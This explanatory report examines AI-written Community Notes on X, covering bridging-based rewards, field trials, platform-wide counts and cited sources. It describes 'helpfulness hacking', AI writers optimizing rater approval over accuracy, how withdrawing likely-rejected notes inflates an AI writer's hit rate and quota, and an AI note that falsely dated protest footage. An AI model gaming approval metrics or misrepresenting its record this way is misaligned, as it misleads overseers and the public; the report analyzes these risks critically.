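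This reward differs from average approval. This example uses the model from the first section, with rater factors of +1 and −1, a general mean of 0.17, and again no penalties. Suppose raters at one end would give Draft P an average of 1.0 and raters at the other end would give it 0.5, while both groups would give Draft Q an average of 0.8.

| | Draft P | Draft Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the +1 end | 1.0 | 0.8 |
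| Rating from the −1 end | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average if three-quarters of raters are at the +1 end | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| Note term (midpoint of the two ends, minus 0.17) | 0.58 | 0.63 |

A writer trained on average approval would learn to write like Draft P, which pleases the larger camp, while one trained on the note term would learn to write like Draft Q.

Li and colleagues warned that a model that only maximized this score would settle into a safe, bland style. They suggested an extra reward for notes that are new in style or take a different approach to the research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) has since used the same name for a related method that takes citations of scientific papers as the community's feedback.

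Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok's training only in outline, giving no formula for the reward and mentioning no bonus for novelty. X used data on what people had found helpful in the past to train the model to write notes that people will find helpful. Past ratings also shape most of the other components. They supplied the labels for the Notable Post Model, ClaimOpinion, the Helpfulness Rejector and the Deletion Model, and determine which examples the Recent Context Rejector receives. Both writing models do research before they draft, and the Screenshot Rejector examines sources directly, but no component in the published description learns from an independent judgment of whether a note is true.

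### Approval and accuracy

A system that selects for approval at so many points can become less accurate if raters miss errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and a filter that has learned to imitate raters passes 12 percent of the correct drafts, or 108. If raters usually notice errors, the filter might pass only 3 of the wrong drafts, for an error rate of under 3 percent among the submitted notes. If raters can't tell the difference, it would pass 12 wrong drafts, and the error rate would stay at 10 percent. If raters prefer the wrong drafts, perhaps because they tell a simpler story, the filter might pass 20 of them and raise the error rate to almost 16 percent.

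Training can have the same effect. Li and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to grow as models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim.

The bridging algorithm offers some protection against flattery. Flattery usually tells people what their side already believes, and a note that does this for Ana will annoy Dev, which keeps its note term low. Raters who dislike a correction also have a reason to open its source and look for mistakes. If they find one, they can tag the note as incorrect, and ClaimOpinion and the Deletion Model both learn from such tags. A writer trained on these ratings should therefore learn to cite sources that hold up when raters who dislike the note check them.

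But this defense works best against partisan slant. A confident tone, a tidy explanation or an impressive-looking link can appeal equally to both sides. If Draft Q contained an error that neither side noticed, its reward would still be 0.63.

Evidence on how often raters miss errors is mixed. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of notes on health misinformation, used a language-model system to check notes for relevance and correctness before judging their helpfulness. Among notes that raters had found helpful, the system's verdicts differed from theirs on relevance in 11.7 percent of cases and on correctness in 14.0 percent. Two human experts reviewed these cases and found claims that the cited source didn't support, distorted details and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The study concludes that raters often reward fluent writing over rigor, although the errors alone can't show why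 raters approved the notes. In contrast, medical professionals found 98 percent of an earlier set of 205 notes on COVID-19 accurate, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). But those notes were written before X admitted AI writers, so they show how raters' approval related to accuracy when no software was being trained on that approval.

Optimizing for approval can also lead a system to avoid true notes that raters won't agree on. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. DiResta recounts that the Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegations of rigging, and that both people and AI writers proposed notes. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports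 that about fifty notes were written to correct the claim, but none got enough agreement from raters to appear.

The Notable Post Model's training data record such a post as having no helpful note, just like an accurate post. If this happens often with election rumors, the model can learn to skip them, which would raise the Community Writer's success rate but worsen its coverage of contested falsehoods. Miller and colleagues break down helpful notes by topic but do not report how many posts on each topic the filter removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

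### Withdrawing notes early

Withdrawal saves raters from spending time on notes that will probably fail. It also removes wrong notes from view sooner, which matters because contributors can see and copy a note before raters have decided on it. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that was wrong about a video of a "No Kings" protest. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted.

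But withdrawal also changes the Community Writer's record. In the hit rate, a rejected note subtracts one from the numerator, while a note that the writer withdraws before the verdict subtracts nothing. Both still count in the total. Suppose an AI writer's last 100 notes would have ended with 14 helpful verdicts and 8 not-helpful ones:

| | Helpful | Not helpful | Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
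|---|---|---|---|---|
| No withdrawals | 14 | 8 | 6% | 22 |
| Withdraws 7 notes that would have been rejected | 14 | 1 | 13% | 140 |
| Also withdraws 2 that would have become helpful | 12 | 1 | 11% | 80 |

This calculation uses only the 100-note window and ignores the cap on sudden growth. The writer gains substantially even when it throws away two good notes. Fewer rejections also help it keep access to the larger feeds and avoid sharp quota cuts.

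Any writer can delete its notes, but among AI writers, only those that qualify for the XXL feed can see their ratings as they come in. A low rejection rate is therefore weaker evidence of quality for the Community Writer than for a person who leaves every note up. Miller and colleagues account for this in their comparison by counting deleted and rejected notes together as "low quality". They also simulate what would have happened if every writer had used the Deletion Model.

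Early withdrawal also gives the first raters more influence. Normally a note needs about five ratings to be rejected and ten to be marked helpful, and later raters can reverse an early verdict. When the Community Writer withdraws a note after three ratings, those three raters determine the outcome.

As a simplified example, suppose the system withdraws a note whenever its first three raters all mark it as not helpful, and that raters judge independently. Say that 70 percent of raters approve of a typical good note and 40 percent approve of a typical weak one. A good note then has a 2.7 percent chance of early withdrawal, and a weak one has a 21.6 percent chance. If one note in ten is good, only about one withdrawal in 73 removes a good note. On average, the rule saves raters' time while removing few good notes.

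The losses would be spread unevenly, though. If 80 percent of raters at one end of the spectrum and 60 percent at the other would approve a note, it would clear the 0.40 bar with enough ratings. Its chance of withdrawal is 0.8 percent if its first three raters all come from the more favorable end, but 6.4 percent if they all come from the other. The real Deletion Model has some protection against this, because it receives the ratings in three groups according to the raters' viewpoints. The grouping shows when three rejections came from the same end, but the model still has to predict how the other end would have voted.

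An early withdrawal can also affect later notes. The Recent Context Rejector's list of 100 failures includes both notes that raters formally rejected and notes that the system withdrew because of poor ratings. If three hostile raters get a sound note about a disputed ballot count withdrawn, that note can become an example of what to avoid, and the rejector may block similar drafts before any rater sees them.

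## Are AI-written notes better? A field trial and a platform-wide count

Two studies from outside X compared AI notes with human ones and had opposite results. In a field trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 13 percent of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18 percent of the notes people wrote on the same posts. In the R Street Institute's count of more than 400,000 notes, AI notes succeeded twice as often as human ones. Both results can be right, because the studies covered different posts and writers, and their notes had different amounts of exposure to raters. Both studies measured approval and did not check whether the notes were true.

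### The MIT trial

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 1, 2025, to January 31, 2026. Both had worked with members of X's Community Notes team on the 2025 proposal for AI writers. Their software published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and the other 783 had no human note. These notes, AI and human, received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X labels AI notes, so raters could see which kind they were judging.

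For each post, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. It was instructed to find sources from the left, center and right, and to summarize how people replying to the post understood it, which would help to identify jokes. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, then decided whether to write a note. It classified 29.0 percent of posts as not needing one and another 6.9 percent as lacking sufficient evidence. For the rest, it drafted a note, which had to pass checks on its links, length and ClaimOpinion score.

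Some of the AI writer's refusals look wrong in hindsight. People wrote notes that reached helpful status on 7.8 percent of the posts it had classified as not needing a note, and on 12.2 percent of those for which it had found too little evidence. These cases don't lower its success rate, which counts only the notes it submitted.

The timing of the notes makes a direct comparison unfair. During the trial, X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of notes, 66.0 percent of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes get a more prominent position and have more time to collect ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

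Because the bridging algorithm pulls notes with few ratings toward zero, a late note can fail even if raters like it just as much. Suppose two notes would each have a note term of 0.50 without this pull. By Laprevotte's estimate, each note in effect starts with nine ratings of zero. The note with 51 real ratings then keeps 51/60 of its score and ends at 0.43, while the one with 22 keeps 22/31 and ends at 0.35. Only the earlier note clears the 0.40 bar. (If the pull is as weak as Andreou and Sirivianos calculate, late notes lose much less.)

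The order in which raters read the notes may matter too. Someone who has just read one note on a post already knows the correction when judging the next, and Li and Bakker couldn't tell which note each rater had seen first. They therefore compared the notes in two other ways instead of using their published statuses.

### What individual raters preferred

One analysis used each rating separately, so that a note with few ratings wasn't penalized for it. Li and Bakker divided raters into three groups by rater factor, which in X's data is negative for people who rate like the left and positive for people who rate like the right. They then averaged the results across notes:

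| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

AI notes did better in every group. But some raters are more generous than others, and some notes attract many more ratings, so Li and Bakker also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between notes. On the scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), it estimates the advantage of an AI note as:

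**AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × rater factor − 0.190 × (rater factor)²**

For a centrist, whose rater factor is zero, the advantage is 0.104, or about ten percentage points. The squared term reduces it toward both extremes, and the middle term reduces it further on the right:

| Rater factor | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advantage in points | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | −17 |

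Under the formula, the advantage of AI notes disappears at a rater factor of about 0.55 on the right, and human notes lead beyond that. A curve this simple can be unreliable at its ends, but the lead is also small on the right in a version of the model that uses the three groups instead of a curve: 1.2 points, compared with 9.8 among neutral raters and 9.5 on the left. The evidence that AI notes appeal to raters is therefore strong for the left and center but weak for the right.

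The lead also varied by subject. It was 17 points on posts about health and medicine and 14.5 on posts about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where good sources are plentiful. On posts about AI-generated content, the lead was about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Li and Bakker's software had no specialized tools for recognizing such content.

The ten-point gap may overstate how much a typical rater cares about the difference. In 21,978 cases, the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71.0 percent of these cases, preferred the AI note in 15.8 percent and preferred the human note in 13.2 percent.

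### Raters who judged every note on a post

For the other analysis, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a given post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. They reran X's scoring algorithm on these ratings alone, so an early note no longer benefited from a larger audience. The average helpfulness score (the note term) was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010 after correcting for testing several outcomes).

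A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean that more notes get published. With only about eight ratings per note, hardly any reached helpful status: 2.40 percent of the AI notes and 1.89 percent of the human ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Li and Bakker also compared the statuses X had actually assigned, in subsets of notes with more similar exposure:

| Notes compared | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful |
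|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Human notes have a statistically significant lead only in the top two rows. The rows based on numbers of ratings partly select for notes that succeeded, because a note can gain ratings after X displays it. The last row avoids this problem but contains only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones. On this evidence, AI and human notes with similar exposure have about the same chance of publication.

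AI notes have a clearer advantage in avoiding rejection. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 0.6 percent of the AI notes had not-helpful status, compared with 4.6 percent of the human notes. The AI rate was lower in every row.

### R Street's count of 423,915 notes

Purnell used X's public data on notes from September 2025 to March 23, 2026. He identified AI writers by a label X gives accounts enrolled through its API. Of the 27 accounts with this label, 24 had written at least one note. He treated all other accounts as human.

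Because most notes never get a verdict, Purnell introduced a measure that ignores the undecided ones:

**verdict success rate = helpful notes ÷ (helpful notes + not-helpful notes)**

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes submitted | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Needs More Ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Verdict success rate | 88.8% | 68.5% |

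AI notes also used raters' time more efficiently. Raters submitted 304 ratings for every AI note that became helpful and 908 for every human note that did. Purnell's monthly counts of human notes add up to about 440,000, which is 12 percent more than the total in the table. If the extra notes did about as well as the rest, the rates would barely change.

R Street has a policy position on this subject. Purnell uses the results to argue that the United States should not adopt European-style content moderation rules, that federal law should override state AI regulations that would burden small developers, and that Congress should keep Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Anyone can check his counts against X's public data, but some of his interpretations deserve more caution.

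Purnell writes that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers and would struggle to comply with state rules. But X had not disclosed who ran these accounts, and by June 2026 the largest AI writer was X's own. Purnell also estimates that AI notes replaced between $577,000 and $3.4 million worth of professional fact-checking. His estimate counts all 31,464 AI notes, although only 5,673 had helpful status.

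### Why the rates point in opposite directions

The verdict success rates in the last row come from applying Purnell's formula to Li and Bakker's results:

| | MIT trial | R Street count |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614 from one AI writer | 31,464 from 24 AI writers |
| Human notes | 1,332 on the same posts | 392,451 on any posts |
| Helpful: AI / human | 13.07% / 18.02% | 18.0% / 8.9% |
| Average ratings per note: AI / human | 59.5 / 109.9 | 54.8 / 81.3 |
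| Verdict success rate: AI / human | 92% / 81% | 88.8% / 68.5% |

Much of the contradiction comes from the human notes, which succeeded twice as often on the posts in the MIT trial as on X as a whole. The trial included only posts that enough users had flagged, so these posts had an audience and usually something to correct. Across the platform, people also write notes on posts that few others see and on posts they consider accurate.

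An AI writer can do worse than people on the same posts and still look better overall. Suppose 9 percent of human notes are on flagged posts and 18 percent of those succeed, while 8 percent of other human notes succeed. The overall human success rate is then 8.9 percent. An AI writer that covers only flagged posts and succeeds 13 percent of the time will beat that average, even though people do better on flagged posts.

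The studies also compare different writers. Li and Bakker tested a single AI writer, which did worse than the AI average in Purnell's data. Its success rate of 13.07 percent was still higher than those of 84.7 percent of human writers and 78.4 percent of those who had written at least 30 notes. The people who wrote notes on the trial's posts evidently did unusually well, either because they were better writers or because the posts were easier.

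X's quotas also raise the AI average. Miller and colleagues point out that the rules force AI writers that operate at scale to outperform human writers. In Purnell's data, two AI writers had verdict success rates below the human average (31.6 and 46.2 percent), but together they had written only 318 notes, 1 percent of the AI total.

Purnell's human group may also include some notes written by software. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes an account outside the API that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, all warning about deceptive websites. Purnell's method would classify any notes from such an account as human.

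AI notes received fewer ratings than human notes in both studies, which puts them at a disadvantage in the bridging algorithm. This probably accounts for much of the human lead in the MIT trial, since the gap closes when exposure is similar. But it can't explain R Street's count, where AI notes succeeded twice as often as human notes.

When undecided notes are left out, both studies show that AI notes were rated helpful more often than human notes. Among the MIT notes that got a verdict, 92 percent of AI notes and 81 percent of human notes were rated helpful. The AI lead is 11 points in that study and 20 points in R Street's count, so a good part of R Street's gap may come from the choice of posts and writers.

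Leaving out undecided notes is also a problem, because the notes that get a verdict may not resemble the rest. Of the undecided AI notes, Purnell identifies 7,040 that only lacked enough ratings, and he attributes the other 15,459 cases to a filter that blocks notes with politically one-sided support. He projects that 6,193 of the 7,040, or 88 percent, would be judged helpful if they got enough ratings.

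Li and Bakker's results suggest that this is much too optimistic. Among their AI notes with at least 50 ratings, only 29.4 percent were rated helpful, and about 70 percent still had no verdict. Some of those undecided notes would fall into Purnell's blocked group, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a projection based on past verdicts leaves out the many notes that remain undecided despite receiving plenty of ratings.

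### What raters objected to

Raters who mark a note as not helpful can select one or more reasons. Purnell reports how often they chose each reason, as a share of not-helpful ratings. Not-helpful ratings made up a smaller share of all ratings for AI notes (31.8 percent) than for human notes (35.3 percent), so the last two columns show his figures converted to shares of all ratings.

| Reason | AI, share of not-helpful ratings | Human, share of not-helpful ratings | AI, share of all ratings | Human, share of all ratings |
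|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 50.6% | 42.4% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Opinion or speculation | 28.4% | 39.2% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 11.8% |

AI and human notes differ most in tone. Raters were much less likely to call an AI note opinionated or biased, but they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. Li and Bakker found the same pattern on posts with both kinds of notes. Raters who were not fully satisfied selected "incorrect" for 24.0 percent of AI notes and 22.6 percent of human notes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They complained less about bias and about missing or unreliable sources when rating AI notes.

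The higher helpfulness ratings for AI notes are therefore weak evidence that the notes are more accurate. Raters are right to prefer a neutral, well-organized note to an angry one with the same facts, because it can be more useful. But raters call AI notes incorrect only slightly less often than human notes, and one would expect a larger difference if AI notes were also more accurate.

The "incorrect" label is an uncertain measure because raters can apply it to true notes they dislike and won't apply it to false notes they believe. If errors in AI notes are harder to spot, because the writing is smooth and the links look respectable, raters could label AI notes incorrect as often as human notes even if the AI notes were wrong more often.

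The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Purnell gives several examples of rejected notes that were factually accurate. One identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Another said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location. Li and Bakker's own AI writer made the same kind of mistake when it took satire or personal opinion literally.

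These notes use up raters' time, though they don't misinform anyone. Raters selected "not needed" 277,282 times for AI notes, which Purnell estimates took about 6,900 hours, assuming a minute and a half per rating.

### No audit of AI notes

Nobody appears to have published an expert audit of the accuracy of AI-written notes. The audit of COVID-19 notes that Miller and colleagues cite predates AI writers. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) reports professional fact-checkers' views on Community Notes and AI. These views can identify likely problems but can't provide an error rate.

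A useful audit would take AI and human notes on the same posts, including notes that raters had rejected or left undecided. Specialists would then check each note's claims against its cited sources without knowing who had written the note. The audit would show whether AI notes contain fewer errors and how many errors raters catch before a note becomes visible.

The evidence on errors so far consists mostly of individual cases. CJR found numerous AI notes that were inaccurate or missed important context. One described an incident in September 2025 as happening after Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, apparently because the bot had no information about his second term. Another described him as a private citizen, but raters published neither note.

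### The "No Kings" footage

The mistaken note about a "No Kings" protest did more damage. On October 18, 2025, the news channel MSNBC showed live aerial footage of a large crowd at the protest on Boston Common. Zesty Walnut Grackle, the AI writer that became the program's top contributor a few weeks later, proposed a note attributing the video to a 2017 protest.

PolitiFact, citing the BBC, reports that the note's links to Wikipedia, Reuters and USA Today didn't show that the footage was old. The note still looked careful, because it cited those sources and acknowledged that the 2025 rally had also been large, with tens of thousands of people. X's entry checks don't test whether a note's links support its claim.

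In *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017*, Thompson (2025) disproved the note by comparing landmarks. The 2017 footage centered on the park's bandstand, where police and barricades kept counter-protesters away from a small rally. The crowd in the MSNBC video stood in a different part of the park. A local station had also broadcast similar live footage twenty minutes before MSNBC. PolitiFact found matching views from four television stations in the Boston area and one in New Hampshire.

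Users shared screenshots of the unapproved note as evidence that MSNBC had deceived its viewers, and some of Grok's answers repeated the claim. Senator Cruz accused Democrats of "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017" in a since-deleted post. The AI writer eventually corrected itself, with a screenshot of its mistaken note.

The rating system worked as intended, since X never displayed the note to the public, but a screenshot can make a draft look like an approved note. A NewsGuard editor told CJR that she could not remember an earlier case of an unapproved note spreading a false claim this way. AI writers submit many more drafts than they get published, so they give people more drafts to screenshot.

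### Accurate notes that raters left unpublished

In the opposite failure, about fifty notes did not correct the rumor about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles. According to DiResta, the broader allegation of rigging began with an influencer's screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the site was updating its vote counts. Elon Musk and others amplified the allegation.

Fact-checkers published explanations quickly, so note writers had good evidence to cite. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* attributes the failure to raters who could not agree even on verifiable facts. Better-written or better-researched notes would probably not have solved the problem.

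Accurate notes often went unpublished before AI writers existed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that users could not see 74 percent of the accurate notes in its sample, which drew on a collection of more than a million notes (CCDH, 2024). AI writers may help somewhat. In Purnell's data, 15.8 percent of AI notes on politics became visible, compared with 5.7 percent of human ones. But he sorted the notes by keywords, and AI writers may have chosen less divisive political posts.

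Success rates count these unpublished corrections as failures by the writer. An AI writer that wrote notes on fifty election rumors and got none published would have a hit rate of zero, however accurate the notes were. But a false note that never gets a verdict, which may be what happened to the Boston note, doesn't lower a writer's verdict success rate. In X's public data, it has the same status, Needs More Ratings, as an accurate note that raters couldn't agree on.

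## Which sources AI-written notes cite

A note's links affect how raters judge it. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analyzed 41,128 notes from October 2022 to June 2023, before X admitted AI writers. The odds of a helpful rating were 2.7 times higher for notes that linked to an external source. Notes that linked to strongly partisan websites, left or right, were less likely to be rated helpful. Training an AI writer on raters' approval should therefore push it toward websites that both sides accept, which may be few.

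### Ten websites and 30 percent of the links

One way to measure how narrow the choice of sources has become is source concentration, the share of all citations that go to the few most-cited websites:

**source concentration = citations of the ten most-cited websites ÷ all citations**

Purnell extracted about 67,700 links from AI notes and 530,900 from human notes. These were the ten most-cited websites in each group:

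| AI notes | Links | Human notes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| x.com | 5,394 | x.com | 12,274 |
| en.wikipedia.org | 3,880 | en.wikipedia.org | 1,912 |
| reuters.com | 2,431 | web3antivirus.io | 1,697 |
| youtube.com | 1,998 | en.m.wikipedia.org | 1,104 |
| instagram.com | 1,407 | youtu.be | 924 |
| bbc.com | 1,331 | help.x.com | 914 |
| snopes.com | 1,234 | youtube.com | 870 |
| aljazeera.com | 1,020 | business.x.com | 862 |
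| nytimes.com | 930 | instagram.com | 687 |
| foxnews.com | 929 | t.co | 686 |
| **Total** | **20,554** | **Total** | **21,930** |

The concentration is 30.4 percent for AI notes (20,554 ÷ 67,700) and 4.1 percent for human notes (21,930 ÷ 530,900). By this measure, AI writers cite a far narrower set of websites.

The AI figure needs some interpretation because X, YouTube and Instagram carry material from millions of people, so two links to x.com may have nothing in common except the platform. Besides those three and Wikipedia, the list contains six news and fact-checking outlets, which received 11.6 percent of the AI links.

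There are also far fewer AI writers than human ones. Purnell's data include 24 active AI accounts, and the seven busiest wrote 74 percent of the AI notes. One developer's software setting can therefore change the whole list of sources that AI notes cite, while the habits of tens of thousands of people partly cancel out. Individual contributors can cite a much narrower range of sources than any AI writer. Mohammadi and colleagues describe one who had written 33,186 notes by January 2025, mostly warnings about cryptocurrency scams, and who linked only to the scam-detection service web3antivirus.io. That account may have been automated. The same website is third on Purnell's list for human writers, and AI writers add few notes to posts involving cryptocurrency scams.

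A bigger problem is that Purnell's count of Wikipedia links in human-written notes looks too low. Solovev and Pröllochs counted 2,298 links to Wikipedia in their 41,128 notes. Purnell's list has 3,016, including links to the mobile version, in 392,451 notes. That is only about a third more links from over nine times as many notes. His list covers only English Wikipedia, and the subjects of notes have changed since 2023, but neither difference seems enough to explain the gap. One possible explanation is that his counts for individual websites cover only some of the human notes in his total.

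Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer because their AI and human notes were on the same posts. They report the percentage of notes that cited each website, and for the ten most-cited websites these percentages add up to 44.7 for AI notes and 41.2 for human notes. AI notes had 1.51 links on average and human notes had 1.23, so if no note linked to the same website twice, the ten websites received about 30 percent of AI links and 33 percent of human links. The AI share matches Purnell's, but the human share is eight times as high as his. Although one program wrote all of the AI notes in Li and Bakker's trial, its sources were no more concentrated than those of the human writers.

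AI and human notes differed in the kinds of sources they cited. X was the most common source in human notes, appearing in 18.7 percent of them and 4.2 percent of AI notes. Reuters appeared in 7.7 percent of AI notes and 1.6 percent of human ones. Wikipedia was about equally common in both, at 7.2 and 7.6 percent.

### More links in each note

AI notes give readers more links to check. In Purnell's data, every AI note had at least one link, compared with 87.8 percent of human notes. AI notes averaged 2.2 links and human notes averaged 1.4. A second link helps if a reader can't open the first one, or if the second source reached the same conclusion through its own reporting. It helps much less if the note cites both a Reuters report and a BBC article that repeats it.

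*Better with Experience* (2026) tests an AI system that writes health notes. The paper scores the variety of websites a note links to separately from the variety of content on the linked pages, since different websites can repeat the same information. The first score, domain diversity, is 100 when every link in a note leads to a different website. The system's notes scored higher than human notes on both measures and on source quality, with nearly the same number of links per note.

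These scores measure the variety of sources within each note, while source concentration measures variety across all notes. Variety can rise at one level while falling at the other. If a hundred notes each cite only Reuters and the BBC, every note has a perfect domain diversity score, but together they use just two websites.

### Why AI writers miss some sources

DiResta's election bot shows that a public source can still be out of reach. An official election website can settle false claims about rules, such as when polling places close or what identification voters need. Other false claims are rumors about an event. A video might seem to show a poll worker doing something strange, or a photograph of discarded envelopes might circulate as proof that someone destroyed votes. To answer a rumor, the bot has to work out what the post alleges and where the event happened, then find an account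 from someone who knows what happened.

The first person to speak is often a local official, but DiResta's bot often can't retrieve the official's statement until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it. The bot's note then arrives later and cites the news article instead of the official.

On Election Day, officials may have published nothing for a bot to retrieve, because they are busy running the election. In 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a website called Rumor Control, which quickly answered viral claims about marker pens and satellites in one place. DiResta considers it highly useful. A similar website that allowed automated access would make it much easier for her bot to find official information.

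Some official sources are easy to reach. In notes that contested a factual claim, Purnell found more than 3,500 citations of US statistical agencies, which AI writers cited at a higher rate than people did. These agencies publish standard figures at stable web addresses. Local statements about recent events seem to be the hardest to reach.

X's checks may steer AI writers further toward websites that software can open. In the entry test, a link would count against the writer if the website returned an error to X's link-checking software, even if people could open the page. On posts with images or video, the Community Writer's Screenshot Rejector would probably reject a note if its source showed only a login screen to software.

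Paywalls could have the same effect, but it is harder to see. *The New York Times* is ninth on the AI list even though it charges for most of its articles. The search tool may have had licensed access to the text, or the opening paragraphs may have been enough to write the note. Nobody appears to have measured how often a paywall leads an AI writer to cite another source.

### Search results and shared models

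An AI writer mostly cites what its search tool returns, a pattern that *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found across several chatbots. The pages they cited came from more popular websites than the search results did, especially when a chatbot supplied a source from memory instead of from the search. The ranking used in the study measures popularity, though the study treats a high rank as a sign of authority. A county clerk's website will rank low even when the clerk is the only person who knows what happened.

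Searching with AI does not always narrow the range of websites cited. According to *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), AI search engines cited an average of 3.4 websites per answer, while ordinary search engines returned 7.3, but the AI engines spread their citations slightly more evenly across all answers. A person who writes a note after an ordinary search also uses only one or two of the results, often those near the top.

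The choice of model affects which sources are cited more than the use of AI itself does. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) compared AI search platforms and found that the twenty most-cited websites received 20.5 percent of citations on DeepSeek and 70.8 percent on Wenxin, both Chinese systems. Most platforms also cited many websites that the others rarely or never used. Several AI writers built on different models could therefore draw on a wider range of sources than any one of them, but adding writers that all search with the same model does little to widen that range. Li and Bakker's AI writer and the Community Writer both use versions of Grok for research, and the Community Writer's accounts produce more than 90 percent of AI notes.

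Indicator concluded that the languages and topics AI writers cover reflect how developers set them up. In Purnell's data, AI writers labeled 39.4 percent of the posts they covered as manipulated media, compared with 13.3 percent for people. They labeled 9.4 percent as outdated information, compared with 23.9 percent for people.

Mohammadi and colleagues found that people had written notes in 103 languages by January 2025, although only about 16 percent of contributors used more than one. A language model can write in many of these languages, and Miller and colleagues instruct CN Grok to match the language of the post, but the sources it cites may be in a different language. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, about three-quarters of the websites Grok cited had English titles. If a note in Portuguese relies on an English article, some of the note's raters can't check the source.

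### Reliable outlets and shared mistakes

Relying on a few outlets can be an improvement if they are better than the sources people would otherwise use. Li and Bakker compared the cited websites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sites. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, sources in AI notes averaged 3.48 and sources in human notes averaged 3.21. Sources in AI notes also scored higher on a second set of ratings, which combines several expert lists (0.787 versus 0.752 on a scale from 0 to 1).

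The advantage is modest, and the comparison behind it leaves out many links. The first set of ratings covered 57.9 percent of AI links but 38.4 percent of human ones. Social media accounted for 29.0 percent of the unrated AI links and 41.6 percent of the unrated human ones. Some of those posts are hearsay, but others are the best evidence available, such as the original upload of a video that someone else has mislabeled.

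Citing a wide range of sources doesn't guarantee quality either. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, consists of articles generated by Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared almost all of it with the matching Wikipedia articles. (Triedman works part-time for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm.) Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources, and its citations were less concentrated, with the hundred most-cited websites receiving 25.2 percent of them, compared with 30.4 percent of Wikipedia's. But websites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable received 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9 percent of Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Using Wikipedia's own standards favors Wikipedia, but it also scored higher on outside ratings of quality.

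Grokipedia also relied less on news outlets than Wikipedia did and more on user-generated content. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) found the same two differences in the October 2026 version of *Epistemic Substitution*, which classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles collected almost a year after Grokipedia's launch. The two studies' results differ on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited, compared with two for Wikipedia, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. This may be because the first study counted popular academic websites and the second measured the academic share of all citations. Grokipedia's articles had also changed between the two studies.

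For Community Notes, the case for citing fewer sources depends on whether errors occur separately or together. Suppose a hundred notes address the same rumor. If each relies on a different source with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, about five notes will be wrong. If all of them rely on one better source with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the average falls to one. But across a hundred such rumors, every note would be right on about 99 and every note would be wrong on the other. Readers would see fewer errors overall, but raters would lose the differently sourced notes that might have alerted them when the shared source was wrong.

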